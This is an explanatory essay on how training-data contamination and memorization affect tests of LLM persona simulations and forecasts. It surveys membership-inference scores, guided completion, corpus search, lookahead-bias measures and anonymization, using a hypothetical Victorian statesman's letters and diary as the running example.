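Fine-tuning a model to simulate a person can make it recite text it had already memorized. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three large commercial and open models on some of an author's books, then prompted them with plot summaries of the author's other books, 81 in all, which had come out before the models' knowledge cutoffs. The paper reports that fine-tuning activated verbatim recall of copyrighted books. This design is very close to a held-out test of a persona. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on 320 of the statesman's letters and its score on the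 other 80 goes up, the model may have learned more about his character, or it may have become more likely to recite letters it had already memorized.

### Copies, model size and prompt length

A 2023 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured what makes a model reproduce its training text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, report its finding that verbatim reproduction increases log-linearly with the number of copies in the training data, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Each doubling of a given factor adds roughly the same amount to the share of text that the model reproduces.

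The effect of copies makes models remember often-quoted people better, especially their most famous sentences. Suppose the whole treaty letter appears in ten books, but newspapers, biographers and quotation sites have printed "I gave the weavers my word" 1,000 times. The sentence then has a hundred times as many copies as the rest of the letter, or between six and seven more doublings. Researchers are also most likely to choose this sentence as a test item, because it expresses his character so well. Developers often remove duplicate documents from their training data, but this would not remove a sentence that appears in 1,000 different articles.

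Larger models can reproduce more of their training text, so results from older, smaller models are a poor guide to newer, larger ones. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how much of *The Great Gatsby* could be extracted from three versions of Llama 2. The extraction rate was 1.2% for the version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 2.5% for 13 billion and 20.9% for 70 billion. A set of letters that was nearly uncontaminated for a small model may be heavily contaminated for a larger one trained on the same text.

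When a test asks a simulation to finish a real letter, the model can continue from memory more easily if the researcher supplies more of the letter. A short question about a treaty is less likely to trigger recitation, although the model may still answer it from knowledge of how events turned out.

### Adding a test to the training data on purpose

A famous text usually has many copies and many commentators, so it is hard to tell from a finished model whether the copies or the commentary caused it to remember the text. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models and controlling how many copies of a test they saw. They mixed between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, into ordinary web text. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, and could solve almost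 none of the problems without the copies.

Scores stayed close to this baseline of almost zero with up to about ten copies, then jumped to nearly 100% at around 100 copies. When the researchers either reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, scores fell back to almost zero. The models had therefore memorized the solutions rather than learned to do the mathematics.

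These thresholds do not carry over to commercial models. For the largest of the models, 100 copies of MATH made up about 2% of the training text. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a problem would need over 200,000 copies there to be equally frequent. But larger models memorize from fewer copies, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that their exact numbers may change with scale.

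The probability that the models gave to the correct solutions changed much earlier than their scores did. In almost all the models, a single copy of the test lowered the prediction error below what the researchers estimated unlimited clean training could reach. This matters for studies that judge a simulation by perplexity, which is computed from the same kind of prediction error. A letter printed only once could improve the statesman's perplexity score well before it helped the model answer questions about him.

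Randomness also easily disrupted memorized answers. The models scored best when they always chose the most likely next word. When they instead chose at random in proportion to probability, the scores of the most contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell more on long solutions than on short ones, because one wrong word can make the rest wrong. A persona simulation that answers with some randomness is therefore more likely to reproduce a memorized remark than a whole memorized speech.

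When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their heavily contaminated models on other MATH problems, the models got worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot them. This is the opposite of the effect in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. The results may differ because the models were very different sizes, or because one study used mathematics and the other used prose.

### Remembering the words but not the person

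Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Hubble*, on a larger scale and with more kinds of text. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into this text, randomly choosing whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the choice was random, any difference in how well the models remember texts with few copies and texts with many comes from the number of copies.

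Larger models needed fewer copies of a text to memorize it, and the same number of copies led to weaker memorization in the larger training set. Memory of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while texts that appeared only in the last quarter were remembered better than texts spread throughout training.

Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize passages from popular books better than passages from unpopular ones, because other training text discusses popular books. When the number of copies was equal, the smaller model showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter model showed a slight one. Fame seems to help a model memorize exact words mainly because famous texts have more copies in the training data.

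Fame may matter more for knowledge of facts. The researchers inserted invented biographies, with made-up birthplaces, universities and jobs, into the training data. After 16 copies, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens could fill in a missing detail almost every time if it saw the rest of the biography, but it did much worse with only the name. They then trained another version on paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. With many paraphrases, this model recalled the details from the name alone better than the model trained on exact copies. Biographers, journalists and encyclopedia editors also keep retelling the same facts about famous people in new words.

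The paraphrase result also shows why rewording a question is a weaker safeguard for persona tests than the MATH experiment suggests. Models that had stored only the text of a MATH problem failed when it was reworded. But a model trained on twenty accounts of the statesman's resignation can probably use them to answer a question in any wording. However, a model that Wei and colleagues trained on paraphrased questions from a general-knowledge exam still failed to answer the originals.

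The chat experiment is the part of *Hubble* closest to persona simulation. The chats came from a collection of dialogues in which each speaker plays a short persona, which might be a vegetarian nurse who keeps horses. Wei and colleagues gave each speaker a random username and inserted the chats into the training data without stating which persona went with which username. They then gave the model a username and ten personas and checked which persona it assigned the highest probability. Its accuracy was close to chance, even though it had memorized the chats.

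The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens did somewhat better on the reverse task. Given a persona and ten usernames, it picked the right username 34% of the time for chats that appeared 64 times, compared with 10% by guessing. The model had therefore stored some connection between the speaker and the persona, but the username was a poor way to retrieve it.

A model can store a person's words without forming a usable description of the person. If the weaver's letters appeared in the training data 64 times, the model might recite them but still be unable to say, given only her name, that she was stubborn, funny and devoted to her sister. It would get an excellent perplexity score on the letters but might do no better than chance on a multiple-choice question about her character. By contrast, historians have already used the statesman's letters to write descriptions of character,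 and the model can learn those descriptions directly.

The result also weakens the name-only baseline as a check for contamination. A model that does badly with only a name may still have seen the person's letters in training. Adding a few of the letters to the prompt could then help it recall things it did not recall from the name alone, and a researcher could mistake the improvement for skill at using the letters.

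The chats were short and scripted, and the models were fairly small and had not been trained to follow instructions. A much larger model might more easily work out a speaker's persona from memorized chats.

### What a name brings back

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names, using 50 kinds of personal fact, from eye colour to net worth. Most of the models were clearly more confident about the famous people. Large models were usually right about famous people's native languages and dates of birth but unreliable about their step-parents and net worth. On a score combining how many answers were right with how many of the true facts came up, Grok-3 averaged 0.54 and GPT-5 0.47 out of 1, while the two weakest small models averaged under 0.2. The scoring was strict. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for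 saying the artist Hokusai lived in Japan, because the answer key listed a specific district.

Then 303 ordinary residents of the European Union tried GPT-4o on their own names. Each person chose three kinds of fact, and 45% of GPT-4o's top guesses were right. This average covers very different results:

| Fact | People who chose it | GPT-4o's top guess was right | Person said the fact was online |
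|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% | 33% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |

GPT-4o did well on facts that a name suggests or that have only a few possible answers. It got only two of 30 people's occupations right, although most of the 30 said theirs was online. Evidently, a model may not remember a private person's details even if they are on the web.

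Other results suggest that models infer facts from names rather than remember individuals. Guesses were right 50.3% of the time for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who thought it did not. Guesses were no more accurate for people with rare names than for people with common ones (45.6% against 50.0%), although a rare name should make it easier for a model to recall the right person. Guesses were nearly twice as accurate for facts that people had seen or put online, but facts that are easy to guess, such as sex, are also among the most likely to be online.

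Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o was not simply guessing the most common answer, because it was also fairly accurate for people with less common traits, such as blue eyes. However, they tested it by having it complete sentences that broke off two characters into the answer. Some of these sentences ended with the first two letters of the true answer and others with random pairs, and "Bl" after "eye colour" is a strong clue. They adjusted for the model's answers about an unnamed person, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

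### Fame belongs to facts as well as people

Researchers often use Wikipedia page views as a measure of fame. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that page views predicted fairly well which subjects models recognised (a correlation of 0.77 across 78 test items). In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), only about 5% of Llama-3 8b's responses about the least-viewed subjects were correctly recalled facts. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to answer questions about rare subjects with fluent false statements instead of admitting uncertainty. A simulation of a forgotten politician may therefore sound as confident as one of Roosevelt.

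Wikipedia page views are a much weaker predictor of whether models recognise people who aren't celebrities. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* found correlations between page views and recognition of 0.83 for actors and 0.86 for athletes, but only 0.11 for computer science professors and 0.05 for little-known researchers. Two thirds of the people and things it tested had no English Wikipedia article. Page views also reflect current interest. Of the 995 most-viewed people in *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of how models use memory when a text lacks the answer, 382 worked in film and television and only 123 in politics. An 1880s statesman might attract few readers today but appear in many digitised books.

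Even when a model knows a person well, it may recall particular facts about them poorly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that as subjects became more prominent, models got much better at recognising their names but only slightly better at recalling dates connected with them. The paper suggests that each fact needs enough mentions of its own, and that its subject's fame helps little.

The statesman's reserved letters would vary in the same way. Suppose ten of the 80 concern the treaty and the other 70 deal with harbour repairs and family visits. If the model recalls the answers to all ten treaty letters and gets 40% of the others right, it scores 47.5%. If the researcher leaves out the 70 routine letters as too dull to test, the model scores 100%.

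## Can we tell whether a model has read a particular text?

If researchers knew which of the statesman's 80 reserved letters a model had read, they could score the others separately. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose this, so researchers have to infer it. Some methods look for traces of the text itself, in the model or in its training data. Others test whether the model can correctly state how events turned out, regardless of which texts it learned that from.

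Suppose the statesman also kept a diary, and a 1931 edition includes his entry for the night of the cabinet vote. The entry begins, "Rain all day. Told the Cabinet I would not sign." A researcher wants to use it as a test item and needs to know whether the model has read it.

### Scoring how familiar the words are

Membership inference means estimating whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training raises the probability a model assigns to the words it was trained on, so a text with unusually high probability may have been in that data. The simplest score is the average log probability of the text's words, which is closely related to perplexity.

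Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, argued that a few words provide most of the evidence of whether a model has read a text. Most words in any text are easy to predict, but an unread text tends to contain a few to which the model gives very low probability, and a text from the training data tends to contain fewer. Their score, Min-K% Prob, is the mean log-probability of the least likely 20% of tokens. They tried shares from 10% to 50%, and 20% worked best.

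Suppose each of the first ten words of the diary entry is one token, so the least likely 20% is two words. A model that has not read the diary gives "Told" and "Cabinet" a probability of 0.01 each and every other word at least 0.1. The score is the average natural logarithm of the two lowest probabilities, which is −4.61. A model that has read the diary might give "Told" 0.03 and "Cabinet" 0.05, whose logarithms of −3.51 and −3.00 average to a score of −3.25. Scores nearer zero mean a more familiar text, so a threshold of −4 would classify both cases correctly.

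*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to classify unread text as read if it consists of common words. An entry such as "Dined at home. Slept badly." could be classified as read even for a model that had never seen it.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, tried to correct for this by comparing each word with the alternatives the model was considering at that point. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the formula for each word:

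word score = (log p − μ) / σ

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual word, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all the words the model might have put there, weighted by their probabilities. Min-K%++ is the average of the lowest word scores.

In the unread version of the diary, "Told" and "Cabinet" both had a probability of 0.01, and Min-K% treats them alike, even though a diary sentence can begin in many ways. Suppose that before "Told" the model gave five words a probability of 0.1 each and 50 words 0.01 each. Then μ is −3.45, σ is 1.15, and "Told" scores −1. After "Told the", suppose the model gave "House" 0.9 and ten other words, including "Cabinet", 0.01 each. Now μ is −0.56, σ is 1.35, and "Cabinet" scores −3. Because "House" was so probable, "Cabinet" is much better evidence than "Told" that the model has not read the entry. If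 these are still the two lowest scores, Min-K%++ is their average, −2.

Min-K% and Min-K%++ both need more access than an ordinary chatbot user has. Min-K% needs the probability the model assigns to each word of a text the researcher supplies. Min-K%++ also needs the probabilities of all the other words that could have appeared at each position, which the makers of closed models do not release. Neither method works with an interface that returns probabilities only for the words the model generates.

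### When the unread texts come from another time

To test a detector, researchers need texts that the model has certainly read and texts it certainly has not. Shi and colleagues used 394 older Wikipedia pages about events as the read texts. For the unread texts, they used 394 event pages created after the start of 2023, when the models had already finished training.

The measure of success was the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen read text scores higher than a randomly chosen unread one. With three read texts and two unread ones there are six pairs, so a detector that ranks five of them correctly has an AUC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Min-K% averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the plain average over all words.

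Shi and colleagues then looked for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. They set the threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 first published in 2023. Min-K% separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.88. They then applied the threshold to 100 books from a well-known pirated collection. For nearly 90% of these books, it classified more than half of the excerpts as part of the training data.

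In both experiments, every unread text was newer than the read ones. Recent text has new names and topics, so an older model will predict it less accurately than old text, even old text it has never read. A detector could therefore do well just by telling old texts from new ones.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed this difference by testing Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile. The makers of the Pile had set part of it aside for testing, so the read and unread texts came from the same sources and years. On Wikipedia text, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.517 for the largest model, barely better than a coin toss. Across the seven kinds of text they tried, none of the five detection scores had an AUC above 0.6 except on computer code.

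Duan and colleagues then replaced the unread Wikipedia texts with articles created from August 2023 onwards and changed nothing else, and the AUC of Min-K% rose to 0.719. Most of the apparent success in the earlier experiments could therefore have come from the dates of the texts, but they could not reproduce those experiments exactly and so leave the question open.

They traced the effect to shared phrases. On average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in the ordinary unread Wikipedia texts also appeared somewhere in the training data, compared with 14% in the newer articles. Read and unread texts from the same period overlap so much that it is unclear what "unread" should mean. Models also train on most texts only once or a few times, among billions of others, which leaves little trace. When Duan and colleagues tested models trained on the same data several times, detection improved steadily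 with each repetition.

The scores also fail when the wording differs slightly from what the model read. Duan and colleagues took texts the model had read and replaced one token in each with a random token. At a threshold where one detector wrongly classified 10% of unread texts as read, it classified fewer than 1% of the altered texts as read. Copies of historical documents contain many such differences. If the researcher's copy of the diary has a scanning error where the 1931 edition has the right word, the diary could look unread even though the model has read that edition.

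More recent results are not much better. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports average AUCs over five open models of 0.56 to 0.62 for Min-K% and 0.56 to 0.60 for Min-K%++, depending on text length. On paraphrased texts, both methods fell to about 0.53 to 0.58. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) suggests why the scores do worse on large models' training data. It continued the training of a small Pythia model on 500 sample texts mixed into other text. With 500 million tokens of other text, Min-K%++ was the best detector available. With 5 billion, far fewer than the trillions of tokens commercial models train on, it was no better than guessing.

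Stronger methods train additional models, some with the text and some without it, to measure the text's effect. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that these methods can succeed on pretrained language models, but they are usually too expensive to run on full-size models. Nobody outside the developer could run them on a commercial model simulating a statesman.

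At an AUC of 0.517, a text the model has read gets a higher Min-K% score than an unread one from the same period about 52 times in 100. A high score for one diary entry is therefore weak evidence that the model has read it, and a low score is even weaker evidence that it has not.

### Asking the model to finish the text

Guided completion requires only sending a prompt and reading the reply, so it works on closed models. The researcher names the source, gives the model the first part of a passage and asks it to write the rest exactly, then, for comparison, repeats the request without naming the source. If the model reproduces the real continuation, particularly when the prompt names the source, it has probably read the passage. The name cloze test, in which the model fills in one missing name, works on the same principle.

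*Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) introduced the method to check whether models had trained on standard test sets. It treats an exact copy of a test item as a warning sign for the whole set. It also looks for consistent signs across many items, because randomness in a model's output can keep it from reproducing any one item exactly.

A positive result can be very strong evidence that the model has read the text. If the model continues the statesman's entry with 30 words that match the 1931 edition, insight into his character could not explain the match. Stock phrases are the exception. "I have the honour to remain, Sir, your obedient servant" ends thousands of Victorian letters, so a model could write it without having seen the letter being tested. A researcher can rule out such matches by running the same test on unpublished letters of the same kind.

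A model's failure to recite a passage is only weak evidence that it hasn't read it. The model may have stored the passage but need a longer opening to retrieve it, or it may refuse because it has been trained not to reproduce books, as GPT-4.1 did after one chapter of *Harry Potter*. It may also have learned what a statesman decided from a text it can't recite.

### Searching the training data

For a few models, we can search the training data directly. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data it used to train its OLMo models, and a search tool called infini-gram can count how often an exact string of words occurs in such a collection.

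Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used this in *Reading or Remembering?* to test whether membership scores were correct. They collected all 429 statements and minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, from February 2000 to January 2026. Economists use language models to forecast growth and inflation from these documents, so lookahead bias is a concern.

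The committee repeats whole sentences from one statement to the next, so finding a sentence in the training data does not show that a particular statement is there. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore searched only for "novel" strings of 14 words, which appeared in no earlier committee document. They searched for up to three from each document, and 416 documents had at least one.

The search found 68% of the documents from 2021 and earlier, and none from 2023 onwards. The most recent was the statement of 2 November 2022, although the model's documentation gives a cutoff of December 2023. A researcher who relied on the stated cutoff would have assumed the model might have read another year of statements.

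They then calculated Min-K% for every document. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, the AUC for separating documents in the training data from the others was 0.77, which on its own would suggest a fairly good detector.

But the two groups differed in other ways. Newspapers quote the committee's short statements, and the search found 183 of the 189 released up to 2022. It found only 69 of 183 sets of minutes, which are longer and less widely copied. Min-K% separated statements from minutes with an AUC of 0.83, so it could do well at detecting membership just by recognising the document type. When Arunkumar and colleagues compared only documents of the same type from the same year, the AUC fell to 0.54, statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

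They ran another check with ChronoGPT, a family of small models each trained only on text from before a fixed date, so the model certainly hasn't read any document released after that date. The average log-probability often ranked these unread documents as more familiar than the older ones, with AUCs of 0.16 to 0.49. The committee's language had changed over the decades, and the scores followed the change. Similarly, if the statesman wrote tersely in the 1870s and expansively in the 1890s, a membership score might sort his letters by decade rather than by whether the model had read them.

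Corpus search gives the clearest answers of all these methods, but a match shows only that the words were in the data, perhaps only because a newspaper quoted them, and not that the model remembers them. If a search finds nothing, that exact string was absent from the part of the data searched, but the text may still be there in a different edition, translation or paraphrase. The model may also have learned it from data that was not searched. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the data for the first stage of OLMo-2's pretraining, and a model can learn from later stages too. Most of the models that people use for persona simulations have no public training data to search.

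### Testing knowledge of the outcome

For many purposes, whether the model knows what the statesman did matters more than whether it has read the diary entry. Researchers can test that knowledge directly by asking about an event and giving only its date.

For each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether the first official estimate of US economic growth was above or below 2% a year. The AUC here is the chance that a model leans further towards "above" for a randomly chosen quarter with an estimate above 2% than for one with an estimate below 2%.

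A model can score above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, on quarters it has never read about, so 0.5 may be the wrong baseline. Among the models Arunkumar and colleagues tested, a ChronoGPT model trained on text up to the end of 2011 scored 0.64 over all 100 quarters, including some early ones it could have read about. It scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have read about.

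This happens because guesses about dates are not random. Strong and weak growth come in long runs, and a model may lean towards "above" for some years because of associations with the numbers, or because the recent years covered by its training data were good or bad. If its leaning happens to match the run, it will rank many pairs of quarters correctly without knowing anything about them. The leaning can also be opposite to the run, and another old model scored well below 0.5. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a modern model shows memory only to the extent that it outscores models that cannot know the answers to the same questions.

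Seven modern open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored between 0.66 and 0.83. A version of ChronoGPT that always used text from before the year in question scored 0.48, and six of the seven were reliably better. The test could show that the models remembered which years were good, but not whether they remembered individual quarters, because few years had both strong and weak quarters.

Arunkumar and colleagues also told models that the committee had changed interest rates on a certain date and asked whether it had raised or lowered them. One modern model scored 0.95, but a model that could not have known the answers scored 0.79 on the 31 changes it covered. With the wrong baseline, the 0.95 could be mistaken for near-perfect recall. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the 0.79 and drew no conclusion from this test.

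A persona test can have the same problem. Suppose a researcher lists 40 decisions the statesman faced and asks a model whether he agreed or refused. If he refused 26 of them, a model could get 65% right by always answering "refused", based only on a stereotype of Victorian politicians as stubborn. The baseline has to be the score of a model trained only on text from before the decisions or, if there is no such model, the score of a simple rule such as "he does what he did last time".

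### Does accuracy rise with recall?

A model can have learned an outcome without using it. When Arunkumar and colleagues used their models' readings of the committee's documents to forecast growth, the models that could have learned the outcomes in training did not do detectably better. Their margins ranged from −0.9% to +3.4%, but with only 50 quarters to forecast, the test could have detected only a gain of about 9% or more.

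Gao and colleagues try to measure both steps, remembering and using, in a larger sample. They turn the answers to their share-price question, which gives the model no news, into a measure of memory called Lookahead Propensity:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A value near one means that the model gives a definite answer, and a value near zero means that it replies that it doesn't know. The measure needs only the probabilities of the first word of the reply, which several commercial interfaces provide.

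Gao and colleagues applied LAP to 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, using Llama 3.3. The model put nearly all its probability on "unknown" for about 42% of company-days, and LAP was at least 0.95 for about 23%. On 7,806 questions about dates in 2024, after the model's knowledge cutoff, LAP was always below 0.0001. This is good evidence that LAP measures what the model absorbed in training and not a general willingness to guess.

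To see whether the model uses what it remembers, they fit an equation that predicts the actual outcome, Y, from the forecast, F, that the model makes after reading the headline:

Y = β₁F + β₂LAP + β₃(F × LAP) + error

If β₃ is positive, the forecasts are more informative where recall is stronger. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this means memory has leaked into the forecasts. They also tested forecasts of companies' investment spending, based on what executives told investors. β₃ was positive there too, but a one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the forecasts by only about 12%, compared with about a third for share prices.

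One weakness of the test is that outcomes a model remembers well may also be easier to predict, because large events attract both heavy coverage and clear headlines. Gao and colleagues respond that β₃ was no longer significant after the cutoff. But LAP was almost zero for every date in that period, and with so little variation in recall, β₃ would probably not have been significant even if the remembered events had been easier to predict.

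Suppose the model confidently recalls the outcome in 20 of the statesman's 80 letters, and the simulation gets 18 of those right but only 30 of the other 60. The gap between 90% and 50% accuracy suggests that memory is helping. But the 20 letters may also be easier, perhaps because they are about his best-known principles. A researcher could check by giving all 80 questions to a model that cannot have read about him. If that model also did much better on the 20, some of the gap would be due to difficulty.

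### Dating each claim in the model's reasons

Lookahead Propensity measures the effect of memory across a whole sample. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) looks for that effect in individual answers by examining the reasons a model gives for a prediction.

Their method splits the model's written reasons into factual claims and estimates the earliest date on which each could have been public knowledge. Any claim that dates from after the moment of prediction counts as a leak. Another language model estimates the dates and uses web searches to check doubtful cases, because models often give wrong dates. For example, a model had to predict the basketball player Kevin Durant's salary as of 23 June 2019. It cited reports of his contract from "late June 2019", and a checker without web access accepted this, although Durant did not announce the deal until 30 June.

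Then the method works out how much each claim matters. It runs the prediction again and again with different subsets of the claims and records how much the answer changes when a given claim is added. The average change is the claim's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a team's winnings fairly among its players. The leakage score is the share of the total weight that belongs to leaked claims:

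leakage score = (sum of |weights| of leaked claims) / (sum of |weights| of all claims)

If a prediction rests on three claims with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first is a leak, the score is 50%.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie give the example of Joyce Hargress, who appealed against the US Social Security Administration's refusal to give her disability benefits. The court ruled against her on 27 February 2018. They asked Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to predict the result using only what was public by 29 December 2017. The model gave her no chance of winning, which was correct. But all five claims it listed as evidence described the ruling itself, including a wrong date for it, so the leakage score was 100%.

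They then removed the leaked claims and had the model write new reasons. It cited the legal standard for such appeals and the court's habit of deferring to the officials who decide them. It gave Hargress a 15% chance, and the leakage score was zero. A forecaster who didn't know the ruling might well have said 15% too. However, the prompt still named the case, and a memory of the ruling could have influenced the number without appearing in the reasons. The score would be zero in either case, because it covers only the reasons the model writes down.

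False alarms seem to be rare. Zhang, Chen and Stadie tested three models on 827 questions that nobody could have answered before the models' knowledge cutoffs. Without web search, the average leakage score was 0.2% to 0.6%. On 1,942 older questions, with the same instruction to use only earlier information, it was 1.0% to 5.2%. Those scores are several times higher but still low, either because the models rarely relied on later knowledge or because their responses rarely showed it.

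Simulated people don't normally cite sources, so a researcher would have to ask the simulation for its reasons separately. If a statesman simulated on the eve of a vote includes "I resigned the following morning" among his reasons, no further test is needed to show that the simulation is using later information.

### Testing one diary entry

The statesman's entry for the night of the vote is 200 words long. To judge any result, the researcher needs texts that the model could not have read but that otherwise resemble the entry. Suppose the editor of the 1931 edition left out 20 entries from the same winter, which exist only in manuscript. These have the same author and period. Suppose also that five other ministers wrote about the same cabinet meeting in unpublished diaries, which have the same period and subject. The results below are invented.

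| Test | The printed entry | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 14-word strings in an open model's training data | Found in two documents | Nothing found |
| Min-K% | −3.1 | His unprinted entries average −3.9, and none is above −3.2. The other ministers' entries average −3.3 |
| Guided completion from the first 100 words | The next 31 words match exactly | Longest match is five words |
| Did he agree or refuse? (40 decisions, including this one) | 34 correct | 26 correct for a model trained only on earlier text |

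The search shows that the entry was in the training data, but not whether the model remembers it. The recitation shows that the model remembers at least part of it. Researchers can't search a closed model's training data, so for such a model the recitation is the strongest evidence available.

The Min-K% result is weaker evidence of prior reading than it looks. The printed entry scored higher than all 20 unprinted ones, which would happen by chance only one time in 21 if the model had read none of the 21. But those odds hold only if the printed entry is otherwise like the rest. The editor printed it because it describes a famous event, and the other ministers' unpublished accounts of the same meeting scored nearly as high. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the subject. Without the ministers' diaries, the researcher would probably have attributed the gap to prior reading.

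The model's eight extra correct answers on the 40 questions about decisions show that it knows more about his career than a model without hindsight could infer. To tell whether this particular decision is among the eight, the researcher would need to look at the model's answer to that question alone. If it gives "refused" a probability of 0.99 when "unknown" is also allowed, while the older model is close to even, the model very likely knows that he refused, but this would not show that it learned the fact from the diary.

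If all four tests had come back negative, the researcher would know much less. The search would rule out an exact copy in the data it covered. The other three tests would show only that the model revealed no knowledge of the text in response to those prompts.

### What escapes every method

All of these tests would miss some kinds of prior reading. The most important for persona simulations is a biographer's description of character that draws on the held-out text, because it may not share any words with the diary entry or mention the vote. Claim-by-claim dating might catch it if the simulation states the biographer's judgement, but the checker would have to decide whether someone could have reached the same view from his earlier letters, in which case it is not a leak.

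Paraphrases of the entry's reasoning are nearly as hard to detect, because most of these methods depend on the entry's wording. A researcher with an open corpus could search for the statesman's name near the word "treaty" and read every result. This works for an obscure politician, but there might be a hundred thousand results for a famous one, and the search would miss accounts that call him only "the minister".

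A researcher's prompts may also fail to bring out a text that the model has memorized, and the letters in a simulation prompt may bring it out later. If a developer trained a closed model after pretraining on licensed archives or private collections that include a diary entry, a researcher who checked every public source would wrongly conclude that the entry was safe to use.

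## Does hiding the name, or telling the model to forget, make the test fair?

Nobody outside the developer can show that a model was never trained on the statesman's letters. Many researchers therefore try to stop the model from using what it learned in training, and two ways of doing so are easy because they change only the prompt. Anonymization removes names and other identifying details from a test item, in the hope that the model will not connect the item to what it learned about the person. An instruction to forget leaves the names in and tells the model to use only what people knew before a certain date.

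### Scores with and without the name

Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tried anonymization on two standard tests of role-play. They replaced the simulated character's name with a placeholder throughout the prompt, collected the model's answers, and put the name back before scoring. They left the rest of the prompt alone, including the names of other people, so a profile of Harry Potter still listed Ron and Hermione as the character's friends.

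The larger test, CharacterEval, has 8,032 questions in Chinese about 77 fictional characters. A scoring model rated each answer from 1 to 5. These are the averages for consistency with the character, which covers knowledge, behaviour and manner of speaking:

| Model | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |

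Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant, and half of it came from the rating for behaviour, which fell from 2.839 to 2.607. In a later experiment on 43 of the characters, with names still hidden, telling GPT-4o the character's four-letter personality type raised its average by 0.17, nearly twice the drop from hiding the name.

In the other test, RoleAgentBench, a judge model compared each model's answers with and without the name, and more often chose those with the name. But the judge's instructions favoured answers richer in "knowledge and memories" of the role, so a model could win by recalling the book.

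*ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) found a more consistent effect with a different kind of question. The study extracted characters' actions from 143 literary works, put them in story order, and had models choose a character's next action from four options. One option was the character's action in the book, and a language model wrote the other three to fit the scene but not the character. The prompt included a profile, a record of earlier actions and the current scene, without titles or names. On 17,560 questions, six existing models scored between 57% and 78%, compared with 25% for guessing.

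Every model's accuracy rose when the researchers supplied the titles and names. Three models they had trained on their own data gained only 0.51 to 1.82 percentage points, less than the untrained models. The researchers conclude that the trained models rely on the supplied material and not on memory. That is plausible, but the training also showed these models many examples of the same kind of machine-written wrong option. Some of their skill may come from spotting such options, which would not depend on names either.

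One published example describes a man who was once cold and contemptuous of the poor but has resolved to change, and who greets a late clerk with pretended severity. Readers of Dickens will recognise Ebenezer Scrooge and know that he raises the clerk's salary, but a small Qwen model chose the option in which he punishes the clerk. The model either failed to recognise the story or failed to use what it remembered. A larger model might have recognised the story and used it to answer.

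Both studies used fictional characters, and in both the effect of the name was small. Suppose the same happens with the statesman, and his simulation scores 70% with his name in the prompt and 68% without it. The model may have relied on the supplied letters in both tests, or it may have recognised him from the letters, in which case the 68% is as contaminated as the 70%. To choose between these explanations, the researcher has to find out whether the model can identify him without his name.

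### Recognising a person without the name

Sarkar and Vafa removed the firm's name from segments of 100 earnings calls and asked GPT-4 which firm was speaking. It was right 70% of the time, and 61% of the time when they also removed the names of the firm's products. They also took 1,000 calls from 2003 to 2022, deleted every year and month, and asked GPT-4 to guess the year of each. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.79 with the true years.

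GPT-4 identified firms more accurately when it saw more of the call. This is a problem for persona tests, because a simulation needs plenty of the person's own words, and each letter added to the prompt gives the model another chance to work out who wrote it.

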